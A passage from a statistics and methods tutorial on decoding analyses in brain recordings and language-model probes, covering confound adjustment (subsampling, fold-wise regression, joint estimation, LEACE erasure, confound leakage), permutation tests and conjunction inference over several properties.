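Recording B is much better evidence than recording A, even though its score for "living" is lower and it beats the raw baseline only for size. Noise can lower the score predicted from length and frequency but cannot raise it, so length and frequency can produce at most 52% for size, and recording B gives 63%. The scores for "edible" and "found indoors" are less convincing. They are higher than predicted if noise affects length and frequency equally, but a system that registered frequency clearly and length poorly could produce similar scores.

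For the language model, the probe's 82% on "living" is only one point above the second baseline, but the last column suggests that this comparison is too harsh. When the labels are shuffled so that they depend only on length, the probe reaches 66%, so the length information in the activations cannot account for 82%. If anything, 66% overstates the contribution of length, because a probe can also use whether something is alive as a substitute for length. A probe of a system that registered only whether things are alive would score 100% on the real labels and about 68% on the shuffled ones.

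Frequency might still explain part of the difference between 66% and 82%. The researcher can check this by shuffling the labels only among nouns that match in both length and frequency. Matching on each further confound divides the nouns into smaller groups, and once most groups contain only one or two nouns, shuffling hardly changes the labels.

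## Adjusting for confounds that were measured

A researcher may not notice that the living nouns were mostly short until the recordings are finished. New recordings with balanced stimuli would be the best remedy, but they may be too expensive. Other confounds, such as reaction time or the size of a volunteer's brain, can't be balanced in advance because their values aren't known until the recording is over. In either case, the researcher can try to remove the confound's influence during the analysis if it was measured.

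Adding the confound to the classifier's inputs doesn't control for it. This does help with an encoder, because an encoder gives each property its own weight. But a decoding study reports the classifier's score, and giving the classifier word length as an extra input will only make it better at guessing "living". *Confounds in neuroimaging* calls this approach counterproductive for that reason.

### Subsampling

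Subsampling means discarding stimuli, trials or people until the confound no longer predicts the property. For the 400 nouns, this leaves 160, as matching on length did. The researcher draws at random from the two larger groups, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with new draws, which might give different results. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* describes a decoding analysis repeated on 100 random subsets of trials, each balanced for the direction of the response and the task rule.

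A continuous confound will never have a correlation of exactly zero with the property, so the researcher needs a rule for when to stop. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, discarded people until the correlation between the confound $C$ and the label $y$ was no longer significant:

$$p(r_{Cy}) > 0.1.$$

The researchers were decoding gender from brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. Men have larger brains on average, so a classifier can succeed by detecting size alone, but the researchers wanted to know about local differences in structure. Brain size correlated about 0.6 with gender. A classifier given only brain size scored about 0.8, where chance was 0.5, and classifiers given the full scans scored up to about 0.85. Subsampling left 117 of the 217 people in the analysis of grey matter and 131 in the analysis of white matter.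 Many scores then rose, especially for grey matter, although having less data and no help from brain size should have lowered them.

Snoek and colleagues found that the discarded people had been harder to classify than the others. A single voxel can show how this happens. Suppose its response is 1 for a living thing, plus 1 for a long word:

| | Response | Nouns in the full set | Nouns after subsampling |
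|---|---|---|---|
| Living, long | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Living, short | 1 | 160 | 40 |
| Nonliving, long | 1 | 160 | 40 |
| Nonliving, short | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A classifier labels the 2s and 0s correctly and the 1s at chance, so its accuracy on the full set is 60%. Subsampling discards only nouns with a response of 1, which raises accuracy to 75%. In the most extreme of 1,000 datasets that Snoek and colleagues simulated, accuracy rose from 59% to 80%. The classifier there mislabelled 75% of the discarded cases but only 20% of those that remained.

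Snoek and colleagues call this a positive bias and conclude that subsampling is inappropriate. They extend the objection to studies that balance their samples in advance. This seems too strong. In the voxel example, 75% is the correct accuracy for nouns whose length is unrelated to whether they name living things, and it would be misleading only as a description of the original 400 nouns. In Snoek and colleagues' own simulations, subsampling left accuracy at chance when the data contained almost nothing but the confound, so it did not create false positives there. Subsampling can therefore help show whether any information remains once the confound is balanced, but the change in accuracy after subsampling does not measure how much the confound contributed.

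The more practical drawback of matching is that it discards data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of predicting physical strength from brain scans without relying on sex. Matching men and women on strength would discard many of the strongest and weakest people, which would reduce statistical power and narrow the range of strength the model is trained on.

### Confound regression

Confound regression keeps every stimulus and changes the activity instead. For each voxel, sensor or network unit $j$, the researcher fits a line that predicts its activity from the confound, and then decodes from what the line fails to predict:

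$$X_j = \beta_{0j} + \beta_j C + \varepsilon_j, \qquad X_j^{\text{corr}} = X_j - (\hat\beta_{0j} + \hat\beta_j C).$$

If the confound is word length and has only two values, short and long, this amounts to subtracting the average response to short words from each response to a short word, and doing the same for long words.

Many studies fitted these lines once, on the whole dataset, before cross-validation. When Snoek and colleagues did this, gender decoding accuracy fell significantly below chance in every white matter analysis and in some grey matter analyses.

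As in the four-run example, holding out data unbalances the training set. This is clearest when the confound matches the label perfectly, because regression on the whole dataset then makes the average of each class zero. Suppose the corrected responses to three living things are 1, 1 and −2, and those to three nonliving things are −1, −1 and 2. If the researcher holds out the −2 and the 2, the remaining living things average 1, so the classifier learns that high values mean "living" and gets both test items wrong. If the researcher holds out a 1 and a −1, the remaining living things average −0.5, so the classifier learns the opposite rule and again gets both wrong. Accuracy is 0%, which Snoek and colleagues also found in simulations with a perfectly correlated confound and 1,000 measurements. The bias grows with the number of measurements and with the correlation between confound and label.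 Snoek and colleagues saw no such problem in a simulation with only five measurements and a correlation of 0.65.

Their solution is to estimate the lines separately inside each training fold and apply them to both parts of the data:

$$X_{\text{train}}^{\text{corr}} = X_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{train}}\hat\beta_{\text{train}}, \qquad X_{\text{test}}^{\text{corr}} = X_{\text{test}} - C_{\text{test}}\hat\beta_{\text{train}}.$$

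Here $C$ includes a column of ones for the offset. The test data no longer influence the correction, so it does not force them to balance the training data. Simulated data with no real effect now gave chance accuracy at every level of correlation. In the brain scans, gender could still be decoded with a score of about 0.7, lower than the score from brain size alone.

| | Effect on gender decoding |
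|---|---|
| No adjustment | Scores of up to about 0.85 |
| Subsampling | Similar or higher scores, despite the loss of 40 to 46% of the people |
| Regression on the whole dataset | Much lower scores, many of them below chance |
| Regression inside each training fold | Scores of about 0.7, all significantly above chance |

A later study, *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, compared the two kinds of regression for decoding sex from fMRI of people at rest. Both lowered the scores, but regressing within the folds better estimated performance on new data. When the new data came from a different dataset with a different distribution of confounds, the results were mixed.

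Researchers have since used the fold-wise version for different confounds. *Family lexicon*, a study of personally familiar names, used it to remove name length. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion* describes removing eight variables at once, including brightness and contrast, from each MEG sensor at each moment.

The bias may also help to explain the disagreement over reaction time, since Todd and colleagues had fitted their regression on all the data. Woolgar and colleagues, who found little effect of reaction time, had instead included it when estimating the fMRI response to each condition. That approach models the signal $s$ of a voxel over time as

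$$s = \beta_x x + \beta_c c + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ marks the condition and $c$ the confound, and passes only $\beta_x$ to the decoder. It works for confounds that vary within a person's recording, but not for those that differ between people, such as brain size.

### Estimating property and confound together

Confound regression fits the confound first, so it attributes to word length any part of the signal that length could explain, including the part that was really about living things. Estimating both contributions at the same time avoids this.

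Cross-validated MANOVA (multivariate analysis of variance) does so for the whole pattern of activity. Sandhaeger, Omejc and colleagues (2023) used it in *Abstract perceptual choice signals during action-linked decisions in the human brain* to separate what people saw, what they decided and which hand they moved. During MEG recordings, volunteers judged whether a cloud of moving dots contained a consistent downward drift, and answered "yes" or "no" with their left or right hand. A cue on each trial determined which hand meant "yes". People were right on only about 74% of trials, so their decision often differed from the stimulus.

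For each trial, the method models the activity pattern $\mathbf{y}$ as a sum of patterns,

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{b}_0 + \mathbf{b}_1(\text{stimulus}) + \mathbf{b}_2(\text{choice}) + \mathbf{b}_3(\text{hand}) + \mathbf{b}_4(\text{cue rule}) + \text{noise},$$

and estimates all of them together. The error trials make this possible, because they show what changes when the choice changes and the stimulus does not. For a property with two values, the measure of information is in essence

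$$D = \hat{\mathbf{b}}_{\text{train}}^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\hat{\mathbf{b}}_{\text{test}},$$

where $\Sigma$ describes the noise and the two estimates come from separate trials. If the property has no effect, the estimates contain only unrelated noise and $D$ averages zero. Unlike classifier accuracy, $D$ is a continuous measure of how distinct the patterns are, and it has no ceiling.

Sandhaeger and colleagues found information about the choice that neither the stimulus nor the hand could account for. It was there even when people did not yet know which hand they would use. Some of it appeared before the dots did, which the paper attributes to people's prior leanings. The model did not include time, however, so slow drift could perhaps produce the same result if a volunteer said "yes" more often late in the session.

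Joint estimation is less precise when the properties overlap. If "living" and "short" have a correlation of 0.6, as in the noun study, the estimate for "living" is as noisy as it would be with $400 \times (1 - 0.6^2) = 256$ balanced nouns, which is still better than the 160 left after subsampling. The method also assumes that the properties' contributions add up. If the response to living things differs between long and short words, the researcher has to include this interaction in the model.

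### What activations add beyond a baseline

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's can hide information. Imagine a layer that encodes parts of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". Because most words are unambiguous, a probe on this layer would do worse than a baseline that assigns each word its most common label. The difference would be negative even though the layer encodes the information that the baseline lacks.

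Their alternative gives the baseline $B$ to both probes. One probe receives the baseline together with the activations $\phi(X)$, and the other receives the baseline and a row of zeros:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\,\phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;\,\mathbf{0}]).$$

Conditional probing measures only what the activations add to the baseline, so it does not penalize them for lacking information the baseline already provides. For ELMo, Hewitt and colleagues used the vector for the isolated word as the baseline. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech in the first layer above it and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so the layers differed much less than subtraction had suggested. In another language model, RoBERTa, the only information about parts of speech that faded in the later layers was the part already available from the isolated word, although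 simple subtraction had suggested a general decline.

To control for a confound, the researcher trains a baseline probe on the confound and compares it with a probe trained on the activations. This comparison is only as good as the baseline probe. If "living" nouns cluster at five and nine letters, a linear probe trained on the number of letters will perform poorly, and the activations may outperform it only because they encode length in a form that a linear probe can use more easily.

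### Shuffling within levels of the confound

A researcher can change the chance level instead of the activity or the classifier. A permutation test compares the decoding score with scores obtained after shuffling the labels. If the researcher shuffles the labels only among nouns of the same length, as in the comparison of whole profiles, the test controls for length.

Carota, Schoffelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Course of Language Production as Revealed by Pattern Classification*, adjusted for measured confounds in MEG recordings of 34 people naming 134 pictures. They decoded whether a picture was of an animal, a food, a tool or an item of clothing with 37% accuracy (chance was 25%). To test whether simple visual features could explain this accuracy, they shuffled the categories only among pictures with similar contrast, complexity and colourfulness. When they decoded whether the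 name was short or long (56% accuracy), they shuffled the length labels within each category.

The category result survived from 150 milliseconds onwards. But the researchers had divided each visual feature only into low and high, so pictures in the same group could still differ quite a lot. Their shuffling for word length also did not account for word frequency. The one-syllable names occurred about 13 times per million words and the two-syllable names about 4 times. Carota and colleagues decoded frequency separately and found early signals over the middle of the head, much like those for length. They concluded that these early signals probably reflected both length and frequency.

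### Erasing a confound from network activations

Linear erasure removes a confound from a network's activations so that no linear probe can find it. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", proves that this happens if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the confound. A linear predictor trained with a standard (convex) measure of error can then do no better than one that ignores the activations.

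Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. For a confound with two values, its formula reduces to

$$x' = x - d\,\frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d},$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, and $d$ the difference between the averages for short and long words. The fraction estimates from the activations how "short" a noun looks, and the formula subtracts that much of $d$.

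The researchers erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance, but they still predicted the person's profession with 77.3% accuracy, down from 79.3%. This is encouraging because gender and profession are related in these biographies.

If an erasure method can use the true value of the confound for each item, the smallest edit that removes the confound is the correction from confound regression, apart from a constant. Standard LEACE uses only the activations, so it can be applied to new data in which nobody has labelled the confound, but it can also remove much more. When the confound has only a faint trace in the activity, regression subtracts little, whereas LEACE still removes a whole direction. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which each dimension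 of a small representation covaried, often slightly, with a different part of the concept to be erased. Erasing the concept therefore removed the entire representation, including the signals that the researchers wanted to keep.

### Two properties, before and after adjustment

The methods give different answers when the property and the confound overlap, and the noun study shows how much the answers differ. In the original set, length alone predicts "living" with 80% accuracy. Suppose another property, "dangerous", is also true of 200 nouns, and 110 of those are short. Length alone would then predict "dangerous" with 55% accuracy.

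Suppose also that a system has one measurement for each property it registers, equal to 1 or −1 plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier can then decode either property with accuracy $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. If the system registers length, that measurement has no noise. With plenty of data, and with "living" and "dangerous" related only through length, the scores are as follows. Each cell gives "living" first and "dangerous" second.

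| | System registers only length | System registers only the two properties | System registers all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 80%, 55% | 84%, 84% | 89%, 84% |
| Subsampling | 50%, 50% | 84%, 84% | 84%, 84% |
| Regression inside each fold | 50%, 50% | 71%, 84% | 71%, 84% |
| Linear erasure | 50%, 50% | 52%, 83% | 71%, 84% |
| Conditional probing (gain over length) | 0, 0 points | 9, 29 points | 9, 29 points |

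Every method correctly shows that the system in the first column contains no information beyond length. In the other columns, adjusting for length hardly changes the results for "dangerous", because "dangerous" and length are almost unrelated.

The scores for "living" are harder to interpret. In the middle column, length contributed nothing, yet regression lowers the score from 84% to 71%. Because most living nouns are short, length predicts 60% of the "living" signal, and regression subtracts that share. It leaves a signal of 0.4 for short living nouns and 1.6 for long ones, so the accuracy is

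$$0.8\,\Phi(0.4) + 0.2\,\Phi(1.6) \approx 71\%.$$

Erasure does even more damage because the "living" measurement is the only substantial trace of length in this system, so erasing length removes nearly all of that measurement. A researcher who saw the score fall from 84% to 52% might wrongly conclude that the system had never measured whether something was living.

In the last column, regression lowers the score by 18 points, but subsampling shows that length accounted for only 5 of those points. After regression, the system appears to represent "dangerous" better than "living", although the measurements for both are equally good. Scores adjusted this way are therefore not comparable between properties that are related differently to the confound. Estimating the patterns jointly would correctly give both properties the same strength, with more uncertainty about "living".

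Regression can even create a dependence on length. The adjusted "living" signal is 1.6 for long living nouns and 0.4 for short ones. In the middle column, the classifier's score was unrelated to length among living nouns before regression, but afterward it is higher for a long living noun than for a short one about 80% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasing an attribute overall from erasing it within each level of the task. Erasing length within each level would make the average activity for short and long words equal among living nouns and, separately, among nonliving nouns. It would leave the middle column unchanged, because those averages are already equal there. The activity would still predict length to some extent, but only because it differs between living and nonliving nouns.

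### Badly measured confounds and nonlinear traces

All these methods adjust only for the variable the researcher measured. If the living nouns are also more familiar, adjusting for length removes only the part of familiarity that correlates with length.

A poor measurement of the right confound causes a similar problem. Suppose a system responds to the number of syllables, but the researcher classifies nouns as short or long by their number of letters, which is right for 90% of them. If the system's signal for length is 1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier can decode "living" with about 70% accuracy before any adjustment. After regression on the researcher's measure, accuracy is still about 57%, although the system responds only to length. With enough nouns, this result would be highly significant. If the signal had no noise, accuracy would be 80% both before and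 after regression, because regression would change the size of the responses but not which ones are above zero.

Linear methods also remove only the linear traces of a confound. Hebart and Baker give the example of a voxel that differs between conditions only in its spread. Confound regression would leave this voxel unchanged, since the averages are already equal. Snoek and colleagues suggest using nonlinear regression when the decoder is nonlinear. The LEACE researchers suspect that no general erasure method can hide a confound from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information.

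Even a linear readout may rank items by an erased confound. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, equal average scores do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. For example, a readout might give every short word a score of 0, and give long words −1 three-quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. Both averages would be 0, but short words would outrank long ones 75% of the time. It is therefore worth testing the adjusted activity with a nonlinear classifier, and checking rankings as well as averages.

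### Confound removal that leaks the label

Confound regression can add information about the confound to activity that contained none. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) showed that nonlinear classifiers can use that information, even when the researcher fits the regression inside each cross-validation fold.

Suppose a neuron fires for 101 of the 200 short words and 100 of the 200 long ones, purely by chance. If 1 means that it fired and 0 that it didn't, the averages are 0.505 and 0.5. Subtracting them gives four values:

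| | Fired | Did not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Short word | 0.495 | −0.505 |
| Long word | 0.500 | −0.500 |

The third decimal place now shows the length of every word. A decision tree, which classifies by comparing values with a series of thresholds, can recover the length from these values and reach 80% accuracy for "living". A linear classifier can't, because the values for short and long words alternate.

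Hamdan and colleagues demonstrated this in its strongest form by using the label itself as the confound to remove. In one medical dataset, the removal raised the AUROC of a decision tree using two yes-or-no measurements from 0.74 to 0.99. Logistic regression, which is linear, got worse, as it should. The problem can also occur with rounded measurements, such as age in years, and with skewed ones, where subtracting an average can shift one group's values into a gap between the other group's. The risk increases with the number of measurements and with the correlation between confound and label.

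A realistic example was diagnosing attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech measurements for each of 126 people. Many people with ADHD also have depression, so the researchers treated depression as a confound. Regressing it out raised the AUROC of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, from 0.71 to 0.91. When they first shuffled each speech measurement across people, which destroys any real information about ADHD, the AUROC after regression was still 0.84. A clinic that used this model might have diagnosed ADHD in people who were depressed.

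A higher score after confound regression is a warning sign of leakage but does not prove it. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions after removing sex, age and education, and attributes the improvement to leakage. But scores can also rise because the confound had been hiding the signal. In the voxel that responds to both living things and long words, regressing out word length leaves positive values for every living noun and negative values for every nonliving one. Accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, entirely because of the voxel's real response to living things.

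Shuffling the measurements before the regression helps to distinguish real signal from leakage, because it removes any real signal. But it can also hide leakage. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, leakage depended on how the measurement was distributed at each value of the confound, and ordinary shuffling destroyed that relationship too. The leak appeared only when they shuffled measurements among items with the same confound value. Standard LEACE can't leak a test item's confound value this way, because once fitted it doesn't take that value as input.

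## Testing the claim that every property is decodable

After dealing with the confounds, a researcher still has to show that the scores are not due to chance. Suppose a new study with 400 balanced nouns gives accuracies of 58% for "larger than a shoebox", 56% for "living", 55% for "edible" and 52% for "found indoors". A classifier that only guesses would also score above 50% about half the time. The researcher therefore needs to test each property, then combine the four results in a way that fits the claim that every property is decodable.

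### From a score to a p-value

A classifier that guesses is more likely to get a high score by luck when there are fewer test items. It has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 of 20 nouns right (70%). With 400 nouns, it has the same chance of getting at least 54% right.

These figures treat each answer as an independent coin toss, which is not quite right for cross-validation because classifiers from different folds share most of their training data, so their errors are related. *Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes, 2015) simulated data from 17 people, with one measurement per person in each of two conditions, and held out one person at a time. If the answers were independent coin tosses, at least 23 of the 34 (67.6%) would be correct in 2.9% of experiments. In the simulations with no real difference between the conditions, this happened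 in 5.1% of experiments.

A permutation test avoids such assumptions. The researcher repeats the analysis perhaps 999 times with shuffled labels to see what scores arise when the labels mean nothing. The p-value is then calculated in the same way as for randomised networks. Each repetition has to include every step that used the labels, such as selecting voxels or tuning the classifier. Otherwise the real score benefits from the choices made in those steps and the shuffled scores do not.

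A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out confounds. Hebart and Baker describe a 2006 competition to predict people's ratings of film scenes from their fMRI data. Many of the voxels that the winning team's classifier used were in the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces, and may have reflected head movement and other physiological noise.

### What may be shuffled

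A permutation test is valid only if the shuffled datasets would be as likely as the real one if the activity were unrelated to the property. Shuffling individual rows breaks this rule when several rows belong together.

Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 50 tokens from each of 20 texts, and each text has one label. If the probe gives every token in a text the same answer and gets 12 texts right, its accuracy is 60%. Counting this as 600 successes in 1,000 independent attempts gives a p-value below one in a billion. The correct count is 12 successes in 20, which gives a p-value of 0.25. The researcher therefore has to shuffle labels between texts and keep all the tokens of a text together. Repeated recordings of one noun also have to be kept together, as do sentences from one template if the template determines the label.

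Shuffling larger units leaves fewer possible shuffles. Allefeld and colleagues reanalysed an fMRI experiment with five runs, and in each run they either swapped the two labels throughout or left them unchanged. This gives 32 combinations, but swapping the labels in all five runs only exchanges their names, so only 16 are distinct. A single participant's p-value therefore can't be lower than 1/16, or 0.0625. With 12 participants there are $16^{12}$ combinations, so a group test can still give very small p-values.

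In the EEG dataset from Spampinato's team, each class appeared in a single block, so there is no useful way to shuffle the labels within one person. Shuffling the labels of individual trials doesn't account for the drift, and shuffling the labels of whole blocks only renames the classes, which leaves the accuracy unchanged. A useful shuffle would have required more blocks per class, not just more trials per block.

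### Unrelated signals that drift together

Two signals that change slowly can correlate strongly by accident. Suppose an experiment has 600 trials, and a neuron's activity and the variable to be decoded each have a correlation of 0.95 between consecutive trials. If the two are unrelated, their correlation varies around zero about as much as it would with 31 independent trials. Roughly two-thirds of such unrelated pairs will be significant under a standard test, which treats all 600 trials as independent. Shuffling the trials doesn't help, because a shuffled variable no longer changes slowly and so rarely correlates as strongly with the neuron's activity.

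Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) had to solve this problem in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, which used recordings from 139 mice and 279 brain areas. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Blocks of 20 to 100 trials alternated between showing the pattern on the right 80% of the time and 20% of the time. Probes can shift in the brain during a session, so the recorded activity can drift and line up with the blocks by chance.

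The researchers kept the neural activity as it was and replaced the variable with substitutes that change over time in a similar way:

| Variable | Source of the substitutes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the pattern | New sequences from the random procedure that had generated the real one | 200 |
| Choice and reward | A model fitted to the mouse's behaviour in that session, responding to new sequences | 200 |
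| Wheel speed and velocity | Stretches of consecutive trials from other sessions | 100 |

They then decoded each substitute from the real activity. The mouse never saw the substitute sequences, so any success in decoding them comes from drift or luck. Some scores depended on how the trials were split into folds, so the researchers averaged over several random splits and did the same for every substitute.

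The correction changed some conclusions. In most regions, wheel speed had a much higher raw score than wheel velocity, which also includes direction. But speed from other sessions was also easier to decode than velocity, apparently because speed follows a similar course on every trial, which made the real scores for speed less significant.

*Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert et al., 2025) used the same task to decode the probability that the pattern would appear on the right, given the earlier trials. In one session, the activity of 160 neurons in orbitofrontal cortex accounted for 35% of the variation in this estimate. The median for 1,000 substitute sequences was 7%, which the researchers subtracted to report an effect of 28%.

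The first kind of substitute is the most trustworthy, because the researchers know exactly how the computer chose the side. The quality of substitutes for choice depends on how well the model reproduces behaviour. If mice repeat the same choice in long streaks that the model doesn't reproduce, the substitutes will change too quickly and the test will be too lenient. Borrowed stretches of behaviour preserve how real behaviour changes from trial to trial but may lose trends tied to the session. For example, the mice reacted more slowly towards the end of a session, but a stretch chosen at random may not end where a session ended. *VTA dopamine neuron activity*, a study of how mice represent value, also borrows stretches of trials, so it has the same weakness.

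The mouse's choice usually matches the side of the pattern, and none of these substitutes separates the two. Meshulam and colleagues point out that some regions with significant decoding of the pattern may encode the choice instead. In other analyses, they compared trials with the same choice.

Researchers can check a decoding test by running it on data that should contain no information about the classes. The MEG recordings by Grootswagers and colleagues begin 100 milliseconds before each picture appears, which gives 20 time points at the resolution they used for decoding. At a threshold of 0.05, about one of these points should be significant by chance. If many are, the test may be too lenient, or the classes may already differ before the picture appears, as they would in a block design.

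### At least one, at least some, or all

Suppose the tests for the four properties give p-values of 0.001 for size, 0.01 for "living", 0.03 for "edible" and 0.20 for "found indoors". Whether the study has succeeded depends on the claim. Let $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(n)}$ be the p-values in order. The claim that at least $u$ of $n$ properties are decodable has the p-value

$$p_{u/n} = (n-u+1)\,p_{(u)},$$

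with a maximum of 1.

| Claim | Calculation | p-value | Chance of success if all four are decodable |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is decodable | 4 × 0.001 | 0.004 | 97% |
| At least two are | 3 × 0.01 | 0.03 | 86% |
| At least three are | 2 × 0.03 | 0.06 | 65% |
| All four are | 1 × 0.20 | 0.20 | 41% |

The last column assumes that the tests are independent and that each detects a decodable property 80% of the time (0.8 power) at the 0.05 threshold.

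The first row is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. The middle rows are partial conjunction tests, which Benjamini and Heller introduced in 2008. The multiplier is the number of properties that could produce a false claim. If only two of the four properties are decodable, the claim "at least three" can pass only if one of the other two has a low p-value by luck. Either one could, so the third-smallest p-value has to be doubled.

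For the claim that all four properties are decodable, the multiplier is 1, so the p-values need no correction. If three properties are decodable and one is not, the claim passes only if the test for that one gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic* (Nichols, Brett and colleagues, 2005) showed that the largest p-value is the p-value for the claim about all four, whether or not the tests are independent.

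Nichols and colleagues were correcting a common mistake. Brain researchers often wanted to show that a region responds to both task A and task B, but the standard software tested the hypothesis that it responds to neither. For four independent tests, that method raises the largest p-value to the fourth power. In the noun study this gives $0.20^4 = 0.0016$, which supports only the claim that at least one of the four properties is decodable. Even four p-values of 0.47 would be significant together by this method. In a survey of published studies, Nichols and colleagues found that researchers very often misread such results as support for every effect tested.

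Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005) replied in *Conjunction revisited* by recasting the conjunction as a claim about $k$ or more effects. Asking how many effects there are is often more useful than asking only whether there is at least one or whether all are present. The researcher can work down the table and stop at the first p-value above 0.05, without any further correction. In the noun study, this supports the claim that at least two properties are decodable. This is the same calculation as in Holm's procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, so the researcher can also name the two properties, size and "living".

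Other ways of combining the p-values can change the answer. Fisher's method uses the product of the p-values. For "at least three", it combines the two largest, 0.03 and 0.20, and gives 0.037, which is significant, whereas the Bonferroni form gave 0.06. But Fisher's method assumes independent tests, and scores from the same recordings are rarely independent. The researcher also has to choose the method before seeing which one gives a significant result.

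### Collecting enough data for the whole set

If the test for each property has a power of 0.8, a study will miss at least one of the four properties more often than not. To have an 80% chance of finding all four, each test needs a power of $0.8^{1/4}$, or about 0.95. The next table gives the approximate number of test nouns needed, treating each noun as independent.

| Properties in the set | Power needed for each | Nouns needed if accuracy is 60% | Nouns needed if accuracy is 55% |
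|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 150 | 620 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 260 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 330 | 1,330 |

The number of nouns a study needs depends largely on how accurately its least decodable property can be decoded, and less on how many properties it tests. Testing ten properties instead of one roughly doubles the number of nouns needed, while a drop in accuracy from 60% to 55% quadruples it. If all four properties are truly decodable with 55% accuracy, a study with 400 nouns will find all four significant only about one time in six.

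The test for "found indoors" failed, but with 400 nouns, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 47% to 57%, which includes both chance and the 55% observed for "edible". The researcher also cannot conclude that "edible" is more decodable than "found indoors", because the scores differ by three points and the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points if the errors are unrelated.

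To argue that a property is absent, the researcher has to decide beforehand what accuracy would matter and show that the true accuracy is probably lower. If 55% would matter and the true accuracy is 50%, the researcher needs about 620 nouns for an 80% chance of showing this. Even then, a different classifier or a better recording might find the property. In the mouse data, Findling and colleagues estimated that they needed about ten recordings per region to reach the significance they obtained. The median region had six, so they think they probably missed some regions.

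Correlated properties make a conjunction easier to pass but less informative. Suppose the four properties are two pairs of near-synonyms, such as "living" and "able to grow". The members of each pair succeed or fail together, so the chance that all four succeed rises from 41% to 64%. The largest p-value is still valid, but the study has in effect tested only two properties. The likelihood ratio of 455 for four successes would be far too high, because it treats each success as independent evidence.

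The Bonferroni correction is too strict for testing whether at least one property is decodable when the properties are correlated. With Palatucci's 218 semantic features, it would require a p-value below 0.00023, although the features probably amount to far fewer separate tests. Shuffling whole sets of labels works better. Each noun gets all 218 answers from another noun, which preserves the correlations between properties. The researcher then compares the real scores with the best score from each shuffle. This method can't test whether every property is decodable, because the shuffle simulates a system in which none of them is.

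### Choosing layers and regions afterwards

The tests so far assume one score per property, but a language model may have dozens of layers and a brain map thousands of voxels. Suppose a researcher probes 12 layers and reports the best one for each property. If a property is not decodable anywhere and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one layer has $p \le 0.05$ is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%.$$

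If the other three properties are easy to decode, the study will then wrongly claim that all four are decodable 46% of the time instead of 5%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Choosing the best time window, random seed or type of classifier has the same effect.

Selecting the best layer also exaggerates its score. With 400 nouns, the highest score among 12 independent layers averages about 54% even when nothing is decodable. *Selective inference in complex research* (Benjamini, Heller and Yekutieli, 2009) discusses the equivalent problem in genetics, where researchers select the gene variants that look most important and then estimate how much each one raises the risk of diabetes.

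Researchers can correct for picking the best layer by choosing it on some of the data and testing it on the rest. They can also include the choice in the permutation test, by taking the best layer after each shuffle as they did with the real labels. Allefeld and colleagues do this for brain maps by recording the highest value across all voxels in each permutation.

The correct procedure also depends on whether the properties have to be decodable in the same place. Suppose "living" has p-values of 0.001 in layer 6 and 0.30 in layer 12, while "edible" has 0.20 in layer 6 and 0.002 in layer 12. Doubling the smaller p-value of each property to correct for two layers gives 0.002 and 0.004. The larger of these, 0.004, supports the claim that both properties are decodable somewhere in the model. To test whether both are decodable in a single layer, the researcher first takes the larger p-value within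 each layer, 0.20 for layer 6 and 0.30 for layer 12. Doubling the smaller of these gives 0.40, so there is no good evidence for such a layer.

These choices can change how widespread a property seems. Findling and colleagues decoded the mice's expectation in four ways, varying its definition and the time window, and found 73, 92, 62 and 47 significant regions out of 242. Reporting only the second count would have made the expectation seem almost twice as widespread as reporting only the fourth, but they reported all four. The counts are not corrected for testing 242 regions, about 12 of which would be significant by chance if none carried the information. After adding imaging data and limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 1%, they found 58 significant regions.

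### What a group result shows about individuals

Researchers studying people usually calculate a decoding accuracy for each participant and use a t-test to compare the average with chance. In ordinary brain imaging, a significant t-test on activity differences shows that the average effect in the population is positive. Allefeld and colleagues argue that the same test on accuracies supports a much weaker conclusion.

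Measured accuracy can fall below 50% by bad luck, but in ordinary decoding true accuracy cannot, because activity can't contain less than no information. The population average can therefore equal 50% only if nobody's activity contains the information. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that some people's does, but not that this is typical. (Cross-decoding is an exception, since a pattern can reverse between conditions and give a true accuracy below chance.)

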